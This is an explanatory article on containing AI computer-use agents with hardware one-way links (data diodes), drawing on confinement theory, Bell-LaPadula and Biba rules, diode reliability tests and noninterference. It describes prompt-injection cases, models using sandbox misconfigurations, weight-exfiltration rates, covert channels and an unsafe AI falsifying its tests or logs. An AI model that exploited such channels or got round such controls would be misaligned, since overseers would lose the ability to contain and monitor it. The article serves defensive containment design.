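# Hardware-enforced one-way links for containing AI agents that operate computers

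## Computer-use agents and what containment has to prevent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse, and sometimes through a command line or other tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that can do this. Such an agent can in principle reach anything the computer can reach, so developers usually contain it, which means limiting what it can reach or send regardless of what it tries to do.

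Most of that containment is software. Military and industrial networks have also long used hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. The best-known example is a network device called a data diode. Related equipment carries only keyboard, mouse and video signals between two machines, or inspects data moving between networks with different levels of trust (a "cross-domain solution"). Such hardware might isolate a computer-use agent better than software does, depending on how the agent works and which harms the isolation has to stop.

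### The agent loop

The agent works in a cycle. In the version that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents for the company's Claude models, a request such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop runs as follows:

1. A program written by the developer sends the request to the model, together with a set of actions the model may ask for. There are 17 of them, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point on the screen and typing text.
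2. The model replies with one or more actions. Often it asks for a screenshot first, because it has not yet seen the screen.
3. The program carries out the actions on the computer and captures the result.
4. The program sends the new screenshot back, and the model works out the next step from the picture, for example a click on the browser icon at a given pair of coordinates.
5. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text and asks for no further action.

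The model can also send a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the program runs in order, stopping at the first failure. This saves time, but a multistep action can finish within a single turn, so Anthropic advises developers who want human approval to ask for it before each action in the batch. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop, and Google's *Computer Use* describes a nearly identical one for the Gemini models.

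The model has no direct connection in this loop to the computer it operates. The model host is the machine that runs the agent program and either communicates with the model or runs it. The operated computer is the machine whose screen the agent sees and whose keyboard and mouse it controls. The operated computer sends images of its screen to the model host, which sends back clicks and keystrokes. One machine can be both. Anthropic's reference implementation runs the virtual display, desktop, applications and agent program in one software container, while the model runs on a remote service.

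A boundary can therefore go between the model host and the operated computer, where it limits what each can do to the other, or around both, where it lets them exchange data freely but cuts them off from everything else. If the model is remote, a boundary around both needs an opening for traffic to the model's servers, and the only way to close that opening is to run the model inside the boundary.

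Many agents also have tools beyond a screen and a keyboard. Anthropic's introductory example adds a command line and a text editor. OpenAI describes a set-up in which the model writes and runs short scripts, and recommends it for work that needs loops or conditional logic. A link that carried only video and keystrokes would have no separate path for tools like these.

### Four harms

The most immediate harm is damage to the operated computer. An agent can delete files, change security settings or install software, whether by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI's guidance lists all of these among the actions that need a user's confirmation at the moment they happen. Checking each action separately can still miss harm. *BraveGuard* (2026), a study of safeguards for computer-use agents, notes that steps that each look plausible can add up to a harmful result over several rounds of browsing, editing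 and running commands. The damage may be trivial on a disposable virtual machine but serious on a machine that holds the only copy of some data or controls other equipment.

An agent can also act on systems beyond the computer it operates, by sending messages, making purchases or attacking other machines. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, defines two boundaries. The "south" boundary protects the host computer from the agent. The "north" boundary faces the network and is meant to keep data in and stop the agent from attacking others from the sandbox. The design assumes that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside the sandbox, without specifying why it turned hostile. This assumption is useful for any containment scheme because its designers don't have to determine whether the agent is mistaken, misaligned or under someone else's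 control.

The third harm is the loss of information, which an agent can cause without any special tool. OpenAI counts both typing sensitive data into a web form and visiting a web address with the data embedded in it as transmission. Besides a user's files and passwords, the information at stake may include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copied them could run the model without its developer's controls. Weights are at risk from the agent's own machine only if the model host runs the model. Bringing the model inside the boundary, the choice made above, therefore removes the opening to the remote service but puts the weights where the agent is.

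Finally, an agent may do any of these things on an outsider's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attack works because instructions and ordinary material reach the model in the same form, and the model may fail to tell them apart. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes a minimal case, in which an agent has the harmless task of summarising a web page and holds a secret token that its rules allow it to send only to one trusted host. The attacker controls only the text of the page, cannot access the rules or call the agent's tools, and does not know the secret. The attack succeeds if the token appears in a message to the wrong destination or in the agent's reply to the user.

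Malicious instructions to a computer-use agent can appear almost anywhere on the screen. The survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists deceptive pages, rendered documents, search results and clipboard contents among the things an attacker may control. Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's own. It trains its models to resist such instructions and runs classifiers over screenshots to flag likely injections, but says isolation and other precautions remain important.

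Containment does little to prevent the hijacking itself. Even the most secure video cable available would still carry an attacker's text to the model, legible in a screenshot. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents from outside, makes the point that isolation limits where an agent's effects can reach, but not what the agent does with the access it already has. An agent with permission to read a mailbox and send replies can leak the mailbox's contents through those replies, however strong the isolation.

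### Software sandboxes

A software sandbox is a boundary that code enforces. The common kinds differ mainly in how much the agent shares with the rest of the machine.

A process sandbox restricts a single program inside an ordinary operating system by checking the program's requests to the kernel, the system's core, and refusing those that a policy does not allow. A container packages a program with its files and settings so that it seems to have a machine to itself, although it still shares the kernel with everything else running there. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a layer called the hypervisor divides the real hardware among several such machines. A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few devices that one task needs, so it starts quickly and has less code to attack. The agent's network traffic can also be made to pass through a filtering proxy, which forwards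 only what goes to approved destinations.

Developers generally combine an isolated environment with limits on network access. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend a virtual machine or a container along with a list of permitted websites. *Computer Use*, from Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, gives each agent a separate desktop, but the operator has to add policies to restrict network access.

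Stanford's *Isolation*, a lecture from a computer security course, describes the reference monitor, the component that enforces the restrictions in such systems. Every request from the restricted program must go through the monitor, and the program must not be able to tamper with it or turn it off. The security guarantee therefore depends on the monitor working correctly. Isolation between virtual machines, for example, assumes that the hypervisor can protect itself and has no exploitable bugs. Some hypervisors are much simpler than a full operating system, which makes such bugs less likely but doesn't rule them out. A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. For a software sandbox, this usually includes a lot of code.

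Containment also depends on how the sandbox is configured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes a sandbox escape, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach outside systems, from a misconfiguration, in which someone has left a way through. The company ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among the evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model escaping to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none compromised outside systems. This is one company's review of its own records, and monitors can miss problems they aren't able to recognise, but it suggests that sandbox setup errors deserve at least as much attention as flaws in the sandbox software.

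### The confinement problem

The theory behind containment dates to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who gives data to an untrusted service, a program written by somebody else. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves wrong results as evidence, or by leaking the data to its owner, which generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can pass information only to its caller. For a computer-use agent, the user is the customer, the agent is the service, and the owner is whoever stands to receive the leaked data, such as the author of an injected instruction.

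Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce anyway. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner must get a copy. A strict format can reduce what a bill might secretly encode to a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing it to zero takes much more drastic measures. Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine, which another program can observe as a change in speed. Any such effect, however small, can carry a message reliably with suitable coding, though perhaps very slowly.

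Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem. Lampson judged this quite impractical, because even reading a file or taking turns on the processor involves the operating system. The alternative is to impose three weaker conditions. The program must keep no memory between calls. Any program it calls must be trustworthy or also confined. The caller must determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

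Steven Lipner's 1975 reply, as summarised in lecture notes from Purdue, was more pessimistic about covert channels. Storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but closing the covert channel seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

Computer-use agents fit these conditions badly. Some keep notes or files between sessions, and *Kairos* lists changes that persist into later sessions as a likely aim of an attacker. Their legitimate channels can also carry far more data than those Lampson considered in 1973. He worried about tens of bits in a bill, whereas a single screenshot at the full resolution OpenAI accepts can have more than ten million pixels.

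Usage has shifted since then, and most writers now count storage channels as covert channels too. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *covert channel* as an unintended or unauthorised channel that lets two cooperating parties transfer information against the system's security policy, without either exceeding its access rights. A side channel has no cooperating sender. In NIST's entry for *side channel*, an attacker infers a secret by observing such things as a program's running time, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. The same physical effect can produce either kind of channel. For example, two virtual machines that share a processor can affect each other's speed, which is a covert channel if one does it deliberately to send a message and a side channel if it only reveals what that machine is computing.

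Covert communication is harder to contain than open communication because a hijacked agent can deliberately send a faint signal and repeat it as often as necessary. An air gap, meaning the absence of any network connection, does not rule this out. Researchers have carried data out of air-gapped computers by sound, light, heat and radio.

### Two rules about direction

Lampson's conditions apply to a single program. Military research in the 1970s produced two simpler rules for whole systems, each restricting which way information may move.

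David Bell and Len LaPadula proposed the rule for protecting secrets in 1973. Every file and every program has a secrecy level, L, and information may move up through the levels but never down. A program *s* may read a file *a* only if L(*a*) ≤ L(*s*), and may write to a file *b* only if L(*s*) ≤ L(*b*). If a program reads *a* and writes *b*, then L(*a*) ≤ L(*s*) ≤ L(*b*), so nothing it has read can end up at a lower level. The ban on writing to lower levels is needed because even an honest user with a high clearance may run malicious software.

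Suppose an agent has opened a secret file of ship movements. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule, it may receive a public weather forecast but may not query the weather website, because the query could carry part of the file.

The second rule reverses the first and protects data from corruption. Ken Biba developed it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. In this rule, the levels represent trustworthiness, or integrity, and untrusted data may not flow up. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. One of the report's examples is a database of transport routes between American states. Many ordinary programs can safely read it, but a less trusted program must not be able to alter it, because military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency.

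Seen this way, prompt injection breaches Biba's rule. Text from an untrusted page flows up into an agent, and from there into files or accounts that the page's author could not otherwise change. Strict enforcement would forbid a trusted agent from reading the page. MITRE's report also considers a "low-water mark" version, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. An agent that had opened an untrusted website could then no longer change anything important. Biba found this version rather disagreeable in practice, because a program could lock itself out of files it needed to modify and would have to be restarted to regain access. A third version lets programs read freely and relies on them to check what they read. Current agents mostly work this way, using the model's training and the classifiers to do the checking.

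*Integrity*, a set of Purdue lecture notes, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Keeping secrets away from an agent therefore protects the secrets but does not guarantee the quality of its output. Anyone who acts on that output has to trust the agent to some degree or check its work.

Lecture slides by Ray (2018) explain that if a single label stands for both secrecy and integrity, the two rules impose opposite constraints and no information can flow between levels. For example, a system whose contents are both more secret and more trusted than the outside world can neither send information out nor take it in. Designers can avoid this problem by giving secrecy and integrity separate labels, but on any one connection, one rule may still permit only the direction that the other forbids.

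### Physics in place of code

Every boundary described so far depends on code to enforce its rules, so a flaw in the hypervisor, a gap in the proxy's list or a careless setting can open a path in a direction the policy forbids. A one-way hardware link has no working path in that direction. If one end of an optical cable has only a transmitter and the other end has only a receiver, no bug in the computers on either side can send data backwards over the cable.

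That guarantee is much stronger, but it covers only the direction in which data travels on one link. It doesn't cover what the data contains, what the receiving machine does with it, or whether another route exists. It is also hard to reconcile with the agent loop, which needs pictures to travel one way and keystrokes the other. The remaining questions are how many of the four harms a physical boundary can prevent without relying on code, and how useful the agent would still be.

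## How a data diode forces data to travel one way

The simplest data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The hardest part is getting ordinary software to work over the link, because nearly all of it depends on receiving replies.

### Inside an optical diode

Fibre-optic network equipment commonly uses two fibres, one for each direction. Each device has a transmit port, usually with a light-emitting diode that turns an electrical signal into light, and a receive port with a sensor that turns light back into an electrical signal. Stevens (1999) made a data diode from such equipment by connecting the sender's transmit port to the receiver's receive port and leaving out the fibre for the return direction. His report for Australia's defence research organisation, *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, calls this missing cable the essential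 part of the diode. Some devices are unsuitable because they send and receive through the same optical component over a single fibre.

Without a return fibre, the sender may not transmit, because much network equipment must first detect light from the other end as a sign that the link is working. Stevens added a third device solely to shine light into the sender's receive port. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, instead used an optical splitter to divide the sender's light between two fibres, one leading to the receiver and the other back to the sender's own receive port. They also put electrical tape over the receiver's unused transmit port.

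Commercial diodes put the same idea in a sealed box. The BAE Systems diode is a repeater that takes in light from one fibre and sends the same signal out on another, and its electronics let signals pass only from input to output. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a Dutch product whose output port has a light source but no sensor, so light arriving there from the receiving network has no effect. This diode contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, so an attacker has nothing to reprogram.

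A diode doesn't have to be optical. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*, cutting the return wire in a pair of serial cables would make a simple one-way link, though a fast and reliable one is much harder to build. Fibre reduces electromagnetic coupling, which can make a signal in one circuit appear faintly in another.

### Why ordinary protocols fail

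Computers divide data into packets and exchange them according to a protocol, a set of rules that both ends follow. Most web pages, emails and file transfers have traditionally used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which starts with a handshake. One computer sends a request to connect, the other accepts, and the first confirms. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything not acknowledged. Over a diode, the request to connect arrives but the reply cannot return. The sender repeats the request a few times, then stops without having sent any data.

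A sender may be unable to find the receiver through a data diode. On a local network, a computer normally broadcasts a query asking which hardware has a given network address, but the diode blocks the reply. Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's details by hand for two of the programs they tested. Other programs avoided the problem by addressing their packets to every machine on the link.

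Diodes therefore generally use the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which has no handshake or acknowledgements. The sender transmits packets one after another without finding out whether they arrive. Stevens notes that this works very well on a small dedicated network, where no other traffic interferes, although it is unreliable in theory.

In the 1990s, the US Naval Research Laboratory tried a compromise called a data pump. It had a high-capacity channel from the less secret network to the more secret one and a low-capacity return channel for acknowledgements. The return channel makes delivery more reliable but removes the physical guarantee of one-way flow, since even the timing of an acknowledgement can carry information. Stevens expected a pump to be significantly harder to evaluate than a diode, because anyone can see that a diode has no return path.

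### Proxies on each side

Software written for TCP can still use a diode with the help of two proxies, programs that each stand in for the computer on the far side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on protecting industrial control systems, describes an arrangement of this kind. A transfer goes roughly as follows:

1. The sending program opens a normal TCP connection to the proxy on its own side, which completes the handshake and acknowledges the data.
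2. The proxy extracts the contents and repacks them for the one-way link. It may also encrypt them or add data for correcting errors.
3. The packets cross the diode.
4. The proxy on the receiving side reassembles the contents and delivers them to the real destination over a new TCP connection. Any reply from the destination stops at this proxy.

Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* calls this a protocol break. Each side still communicates normally, but the acknowledgement the sending program receives means only that the nearby proxy has the data. If the data is then lost on the link, the sending program has already been told that the transfer succeeded.

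Stevens built a version for email and files. A program on the sending side took each message from an ordinary mail server and gave it a serial number. It sent the message's type, length, origin and destination, then the message, then a notice that the transmission was complete. A lock let only one program use the diode at a time, so the receiver never had to separate overlapping transmissions. On the receiving side, a second program passed the message to another mail server and kept a log.

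News feeds and copies of selected web pages could cross in the same way. Stevens thought even a database could be copied across, if the sender transmitted each change without waiting for the copy to confirm it. In each case the sender decides what to send. A user on the receiving side can read a copied web page but cannot click a link to request another. An agent's loop of screenshots and clicks has the same problem.

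### Coping with lost packets

Because the receiver cannot request a missing packet, the sender has to allow for losses in advance. The simplest precaution is to limit the sending speed. Arriving packets wait in a buffer, an area of memory, until the receiving program reads them. When the buffer is full, the computer discards any new packets. Stevens recommended a fast receiving machine with a large buffer, and adjustable pauses between packets if the machine still could not keep up. In earlier Australian experiments that Stevens cites, a well-configured receiver lost nothing at up to 98% of the theoretical capacity of a 10-megabit-per-second link.

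The sender can also guard against lost packets by transmitting each one more than once. Suppose a file takes 10,000 packets, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going missing. If the sender transmits each packet once, about ten will go missing on average, and the chance that the whole file arrives is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If it transmits everything twice, a packet is missing only when both copies fail, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and the chance of a complete file rises to about 99%. A third copy would raise it to about 99.999%. However, sending everything twice halves the transfer speed.

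Losses tend to come in clusters, so the order of the copies matters. If the sender transmits packets A, B and C as AABBCC, an interruption that destroys two neighbouring packets can destroy both copies of A. If it sends ABCABC, one copy of each packet survives the loss of any three neighbouring packets.

Forward error correction needs less extra data than repetition. The sender transmits additional packets calculated from the originals, and the receiver uses them to work out what is missing. For example, if two packets contain the numbers 5 and 8, the sender can add a third containing their sum, 13. The receiver can then recover both numbers if any one of the three packets is lost. This requires 50% extra data, compared with 100% for sending every packet twice. If two packets are lost, the receiver cannot recover both numbers. Practical codes are more elaborate, but they can also recover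 from only a limited number of lost packets.

The receiver also needs to know when a transfer has failed. It can detect errors by recalculating a checksum, a short value calculated from the data, and comparing it with the one the sender supplied. In *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, a 1990s patent, the sender transmits everything twice, and a warning signal goes off at the secured computer if both copies contain errors. A gap in Stevens's serial numbers reveals a missing message. Someone on the receiving side can then list the missing messages for the sender to transmit again. Stevens specifies that the list must not go back electronically, because that could create a covert channel.

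### A diode from $70 of parts

Story, of Clark University in Massachusetts, and den Besten, of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, tested how well a cheap diode works with free software. They used the splitter and two converters between ordinary network cable and fibre. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. The prices aren't directly comparable because commercial diodes come with their own transfer software, some have security certificates, and the $70 excludes the computers at each end.

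The researchers used the diode to connect two small Intel computers running Linux, and later two Apple Mac minis. In each of 10,000 trials per configuration, they sent 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared checksums of the sent and received data. The computers also had ordinary two-way network connections for running the experiment, so they were not isolated, and the trials tested only the reliability of transfers.

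To find out why packets go missing, Story and den Besten first wrote a minimal program with no repetition or error correction, so that losing a single packet would spoil a transfer. On Linux, 99.99% of the losses occurred because the receiving program read packets too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Other causes accounted for about one loss in 50 million packets, so better optical parts would have made almost no difference.

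The most useful remedy was to let one part of the receiving program read from the network while another part wrote out the data. At 500 megabits per second, all transfers succeeded, compared with 32.62% when a single part did both jobs. The single-part version did better with no speed limit, at 99.61%, so slowing the sender down does not always help. Enlarging the buffer from 213 kilobytes to 8.4 megabytes also raised the success rate from 9.85% to 99.99% in transfers with small packets and no speed limit, but on Linux this requires administrator rights.

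Story and den Besten then tested three existing programs, netcat, UDPcast and lidi, and wrote their own, called pydiode. The last of these sends packets in groups of 100 and transmits each group twice by default, so it can survive the loss of up to 100 packets in a row. The longest unbroken run of losses they reported on the Macs was 80. A checksum at the end tells the receiver whether the whole transfer succeeded. The results on Linux were:

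| Program | Protection against loss | Example of an unreliable configuration | Fastest configuration with no failures | Average time for 1 gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% succeeded | None (it has no relevant options) | – |
| UDPcast | Forward error correction, speed limit | 78.79% with both turned off | 32 correction packets per 128 data packets, at up to 750 megabits per second | 3.98 s |
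| lidi | Forward error correction | 99.29% with the default 2% of extra data | 50% extra data | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Repetition, speed limit, checksum | 99.62% sending once with no speed limit | Sending twice with no speed limit | 2.35 s |

Error correction did not make up for a slow receiver. UDPcast, which can send only small packets, took longer than pydiode despite its more sophisticated coding. When the buffer overflowed badly, more packets were lost than the correction data could replace. Story and den Besten advise developers to reduce packet loss first, then correct the losses that remain.

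The programs also differ greatly in size. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and UDPcast has 7,709. Lidi has 3,592 of its own but relies on outside libraries with another 887,355. None of this code affects the direction of the link, but the code on the receiving side must process whatever arrives, so a flaw there could let an attacker on the sending side break into the receiving side.

These results come from only two kinds of computer. Even 10,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so 100% reliability is hard to tell apart from 99.99%. The Macs also crashed after 35 to 71 hours of repeated large transfers, apparently because of a fault in their operating system rather than in the diode. Nobody can say whether the expensive products do better, because their manufacturers do not publish reliability figures.

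### From defence research to nuclear plants

Data diodes came out of work on classified networks. Stevens traces the research to a 1988 paper by Fred Cohen on "digital diodes". According to *Starlight*, a short history by Australia's defence research agency, DST Group, Mark Anderson invented STUBS, a forerunner of the Starlight device, at the agency in 1991 and was the principal inventor of Starlight in 1992. Starlight let people at secure computers use insecure networks such as the internet. The agency licensed it to the Tenix Group in 1996, and by October 2002 more than 4,500 were in daily use worldwide. BAE Systems later took over the licence.

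American researchers arrived at a similar design through arms control. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes how Curt Nilsen wanted to make unclassified monitoring data available to people on both classified and unclassified computers. Nilsen solved this with a light-emitting diode facing a photodetector.

Today the two main groups of data diode users protect different things. Military and intelligence agencies let data into a secret network while preventing its secrets from leaving, as the Bell–LaPadula rule requires. Industrial operators let readings out of a control system while preventing outsiders from interfering with it, in line with Biba's rule. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, states that plants isolate their critical systems with either air gaps or hardware-based isolation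 devices. The side of a diode an agent should be on depends on what the operator wants to protect.

Diodes remain uncommon elsewhere. Story and den Besten cite a 2024 industry survey which found that diodes were less widely adopted than other security technologies, possibly because of their reputation for complexity and cost. Their results suggest that the hardware no longer has to be expensive, although making software work reliably over it still takes some care.

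### What the highest certificates examine

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires a formally verified design and thorough testing. In 2005, the Starlight Interactive Link became the first security device to receive an EAL7 certificate, after the Australian agency supplied mathematical proofs that the design met its security objectives.

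More recently, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI (2026), certified a Danish product, the Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE, at the same level. It is a small plug-in module that converts light to an electrical signal without processing the data. An independent laboratory tested it, tried to break it and concluded that it could resist attackers with high attack potential in its intended environment. The certificate is valid until February 2031, but BSI can revoke it earlier if an exploitable weakness is found.

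The evaluation examined only whether information could pass from the output back to the input. The assurance level indicates how thoroughly the evaluators checked this, and a device that does so little is much easier to check exhaustively than a hypervisor or an operating system. The evaluation did not cover whether data arrives intact or is safe to open.

The certificate also comes with conditions. The installer must be competent at preventing signal leakage and must follow the manufacturer's guide. The owner must keep unauthorised people away from the module and supply it with power within set limits. The manufacturer must deliver the sealed module in person. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh set similar conditions for the Dutch diode. The two networks must have no other connection, and all diodes between them must point the same way. The receiving network must not be able to control the diode's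 power, because switching it on and off could send a signal back.

### Direction without a guarantee of content

A correctly installed diode guarantees that no data passes through it from the receiving side to the sending side. According to Stevens, an inspector can confirm this by checking only two things: that no fibre runs from the receiver's transmit port back to the sender, and that nobody has replaced the receiver's sensor with a component that can also emit light. The trusted computing base for direction is therefore a few optical parts, although the guarantee also depends on the people who install and guard them.

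A data diode protects both the receiving network's secrets and the sending network's integrity. An intruder on the receiving side cannot send anything out through the diode or use it to change data or settings on the sending side. Attackers can still use any other connection to either network.

The hardware does not make the data safe. A file that crosses the diode may contain a virus, and Stevens points out that such code could destroy or alter data on the receiving side or overload its systems. Owl Cyber Defense says that a protocol break stops malicious data hidden in packet headers, the address labels on packets. That is plausible because the receiving proxy writes new headers, but the packets' contents still get through, including any prompt injection in a web page.

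Stevens suggests adding a filter that rejects packets not meant for the diode's own software, and a virus checker to scan the rest. Both are useful, but they are software, and Stevens does not give them the same level of assurance as the hardware. A cross-domain solution inspects the contents more thoroughly.

A diode does not control what the sender transmits. A malicious program on the sending side can send any data it can read, and the optical hardware cannot distinguish a large theft from a routine transfer. For this reason, operators do not usually use a diode to send data from a secret network to a less secret one.

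## Which way the diode points and what an agent can then do

A data diode lets data pass in only one direction, so its effect on an agent depends on which way the operator installs it. Suppose the model host and the computer the agent operates are both in a closed zone, and every connection between the zone and the outside world goes through a diode. Screenshots and clicks don't cross the diode, so the agent loop works as usual.

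The operator can install an inward diode, which only lets data enter the zone; an outward diode, which only lets data leave; or one of each. Two tasks show why the choice matters. In the first, a company's agent sorts 500 supplier invoices into 16 spending categories, and everything it needs exists before it starts. In the second, the agent books a flight on a live website, where each page depends on what the agent clicked on the previous one.

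### Data can enter but not leave

An inward diode enforces the Bell–LaPadula rule, so it protects the zone's secrets even if an attacker has taken over the machines that hold them, as Story and den Besten point out. A hijacked agent could read every file in the zone, including the model's weights, but it couldn't send them out. It couldn't act on outside systems either, because sending an email, buying something and attacking a server all require data to leave.

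The agent can still damage the operated computer, so the operator should keep backups or use a machine that is easy to replace. Prompt injection also remains possible, since an attacker's text can enter along with the ordinary data. The attacker gets no reply, so they cannot find out whether the injection worked or adapt it to what the agent has found, but they can still spoil the agent's work. For example, hidden text in one invoice might lead the agent to put other suppliers' invoices in the wrong categories.

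The agent can sort all 500 invoices, but the finished table stays in the zone. That is fine if the person who needs it works there, as an analyst on a secret network might. Otherwise someone has to carry the table out, perhaps on a USB drive, which Story and den Besten call cumbersome and insecure. The drive is also an outbound path that the diode does not control, and a malicious agent could put other data on it.

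The agent cannot book the flight. The operator could copy pages of fares into the zone, and the agent could recommend a fare, but a person would have to book it on another computer, and the price might have changed by then.

An inward diode also prevents people outside from seeing what the agent is doing, though they can still send it new instructions or a command to stop.

### Data can leave but not enter

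With an outward diode, the operator loads the model, the instructions and the invoices, and then seals the zone. After that, nobody outside can use the link to tamper with the zone or send in a new prompt injection, as Biba's rule requires. But anything harmful in the loaded material is already inside, including any instructions hidden in the suppliers' invoices.

This placement suits the invoice task well, because the agent can sort the batch and send the table across the diode to the accounts department. Flight booking fails again, because the agent could send a request to the website but would never see the list of flights.

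A diode that points outward does not protect the zone's secrets. The agent can send out the invoices, any passwords it finds, or the model itself. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take under ten minutes to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second. The agent can also do some harm to outside systems. It cannot carry on an exchange with a web server, but it can send a false payment instruction or an infected file, and the damage depends on what the receiving software does with it.

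An outward diode is more useful for keeping records. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) point out that disconnecting an AI from the internet does not protect the systems that monitor it, the integrity of its tests or the hardware it runs on. They expect an unsafe AI to have reasons to falsify its tests. If the zone immediately sends each log entry through a diode to a machine that only appends to the log, the agent cannot later delete the entry unless it finds a flaw in the receiving software. It can still send false entries if it controls the program that writes them.

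When the link carries data only out of the agent's zone, supervisors can watch the agent from outside but cannot use the link to stop it, so they need another way, such as a switch that cuts the zone's power.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, a precise way to state what a one-way link guarantees. Rushby's version, in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), divides a system into security domains, such as the zone and the outside world. Domain *u* is noninterfering with domain *v* if nothing *u* does can influence what *v* later observes.

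Rushby turns this into a test. The system starts in a fixed state and goes through a sequence of actions, α, by all the domains. One domain then performs an action *a* and observes the output. Next, the sequence runs again from the start, without any of the actions by domains that the policy forbids from influencing the observer. Rushby calls this deletion purging. The system is secure if the observer gets the same output both times, for every possible α and *a*:

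test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α, dom(*a*)), *a*)

Here dom(*a*) is the domain that performs *a*, and test(α, *a*) is the output it observes after the sequence α.

Suppose the zone has only an inward diode. Someone outside sends in the invoices, the agent opens them, someone outside sends a correction, and the agent searches the disk for passwords. A person then checks an office computer outside the zone. Purging removes the agent's two actions and keeps the two deliveries. The office computer shows the same thing either way, because nothing the agent did could reach it. This is true whatever the agent does, so the operator doesn't need to know how the model works or what its goals are. With only an outward diode, the test applies in the other direction. Purging removes everything that happened outside after the operator sealed the zone, and the zone behaves the same with or without those events.

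Rushby prefers this kind of definition to models such as Bell and LaPadula's, which describe a mechanism for controlling access. It is easy to build a system that follows the letter of an access rule but is obviously insecure. Noninterference specifies the result and leaves the mechanism open. But it covers only the outputs included in the model, so a proof of noninterference does not apply to heat or radio emissions if the model leaves them out.

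### One diode in each direction

An operator who wants fresh data in and results out might install both diodes. The policy must then allow the zone and the outside world to influence each other. Purging therefore removes nothing, and the equation becomes test(α, *a*) = test(α, *a*), which is true of every system, including one with an ordinary network cable.

If two diodes connect the same networks in opposite directions, each still passes data only one way, but its security guarantee is lost because that depended on there being no path in the other direction. An intruder could send commands through the inward diode and read the results through the outward one. This is why van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh require all diodes between two networks to point the same way.

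The pair of diodes still has some advantages over a cable. GCSB's *Diodes*, a section of the New Zealand government's information security manual, notes that diodes force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes an attacker's work much harder. Separate paths also give the operator a fixed place to check traffic in each direction.

Rushby's report includes a theory for arrangements like this, called channel control. The main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a public network. Message bodies go through an encryption unit, while the headers, which the network has to read, go around it through a bypass. The policy allows the side with the readable messages to influence the public side only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this, because it only allows or forbids influence between two domains. In the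 modified definition, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, an action on the readable side may affect the public side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts after it.

The same policy fits an agent's zone. Data may leave only through a checker, a separate machine that inspects it. A diode from the zone to the checker and another from the checker to the outside world would enforce this route in hardware, provided there was no other way out. Rushby adds that what a go-between such as the checker must do is a separate problem. The diodes can force all files through the checker, but the checker relies on software to inspect them.

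The output is much easier to check if it has a strict format. For the invoice task, the checker could accept only a list of 500 category numbers, in the order of the invoices, and write a new file from them. Choosing one of 16 categories takes 4 bits, so the list can hold at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. That is hundreds of millions of times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model, but still enough to leak several passwords, so some leakage remains possible, as with Lampson's bill. A person who compared a sample of the invoices with their categories might notice if the agent had sorted them strangely.

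The operator can also limit the link's data rate, which protects very large secrets but does almost nothing for short ones. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines a different problem, in which inspectors monitor a data centre whose owner may be cheating on an international agreement. It argues that defences that tolerate a few kilobits per second of leakage are far cheaper than ones that try to stop every leak. At 5 kilobits per second, copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years, but copying a 16-character password would take less than a tenth of a second.

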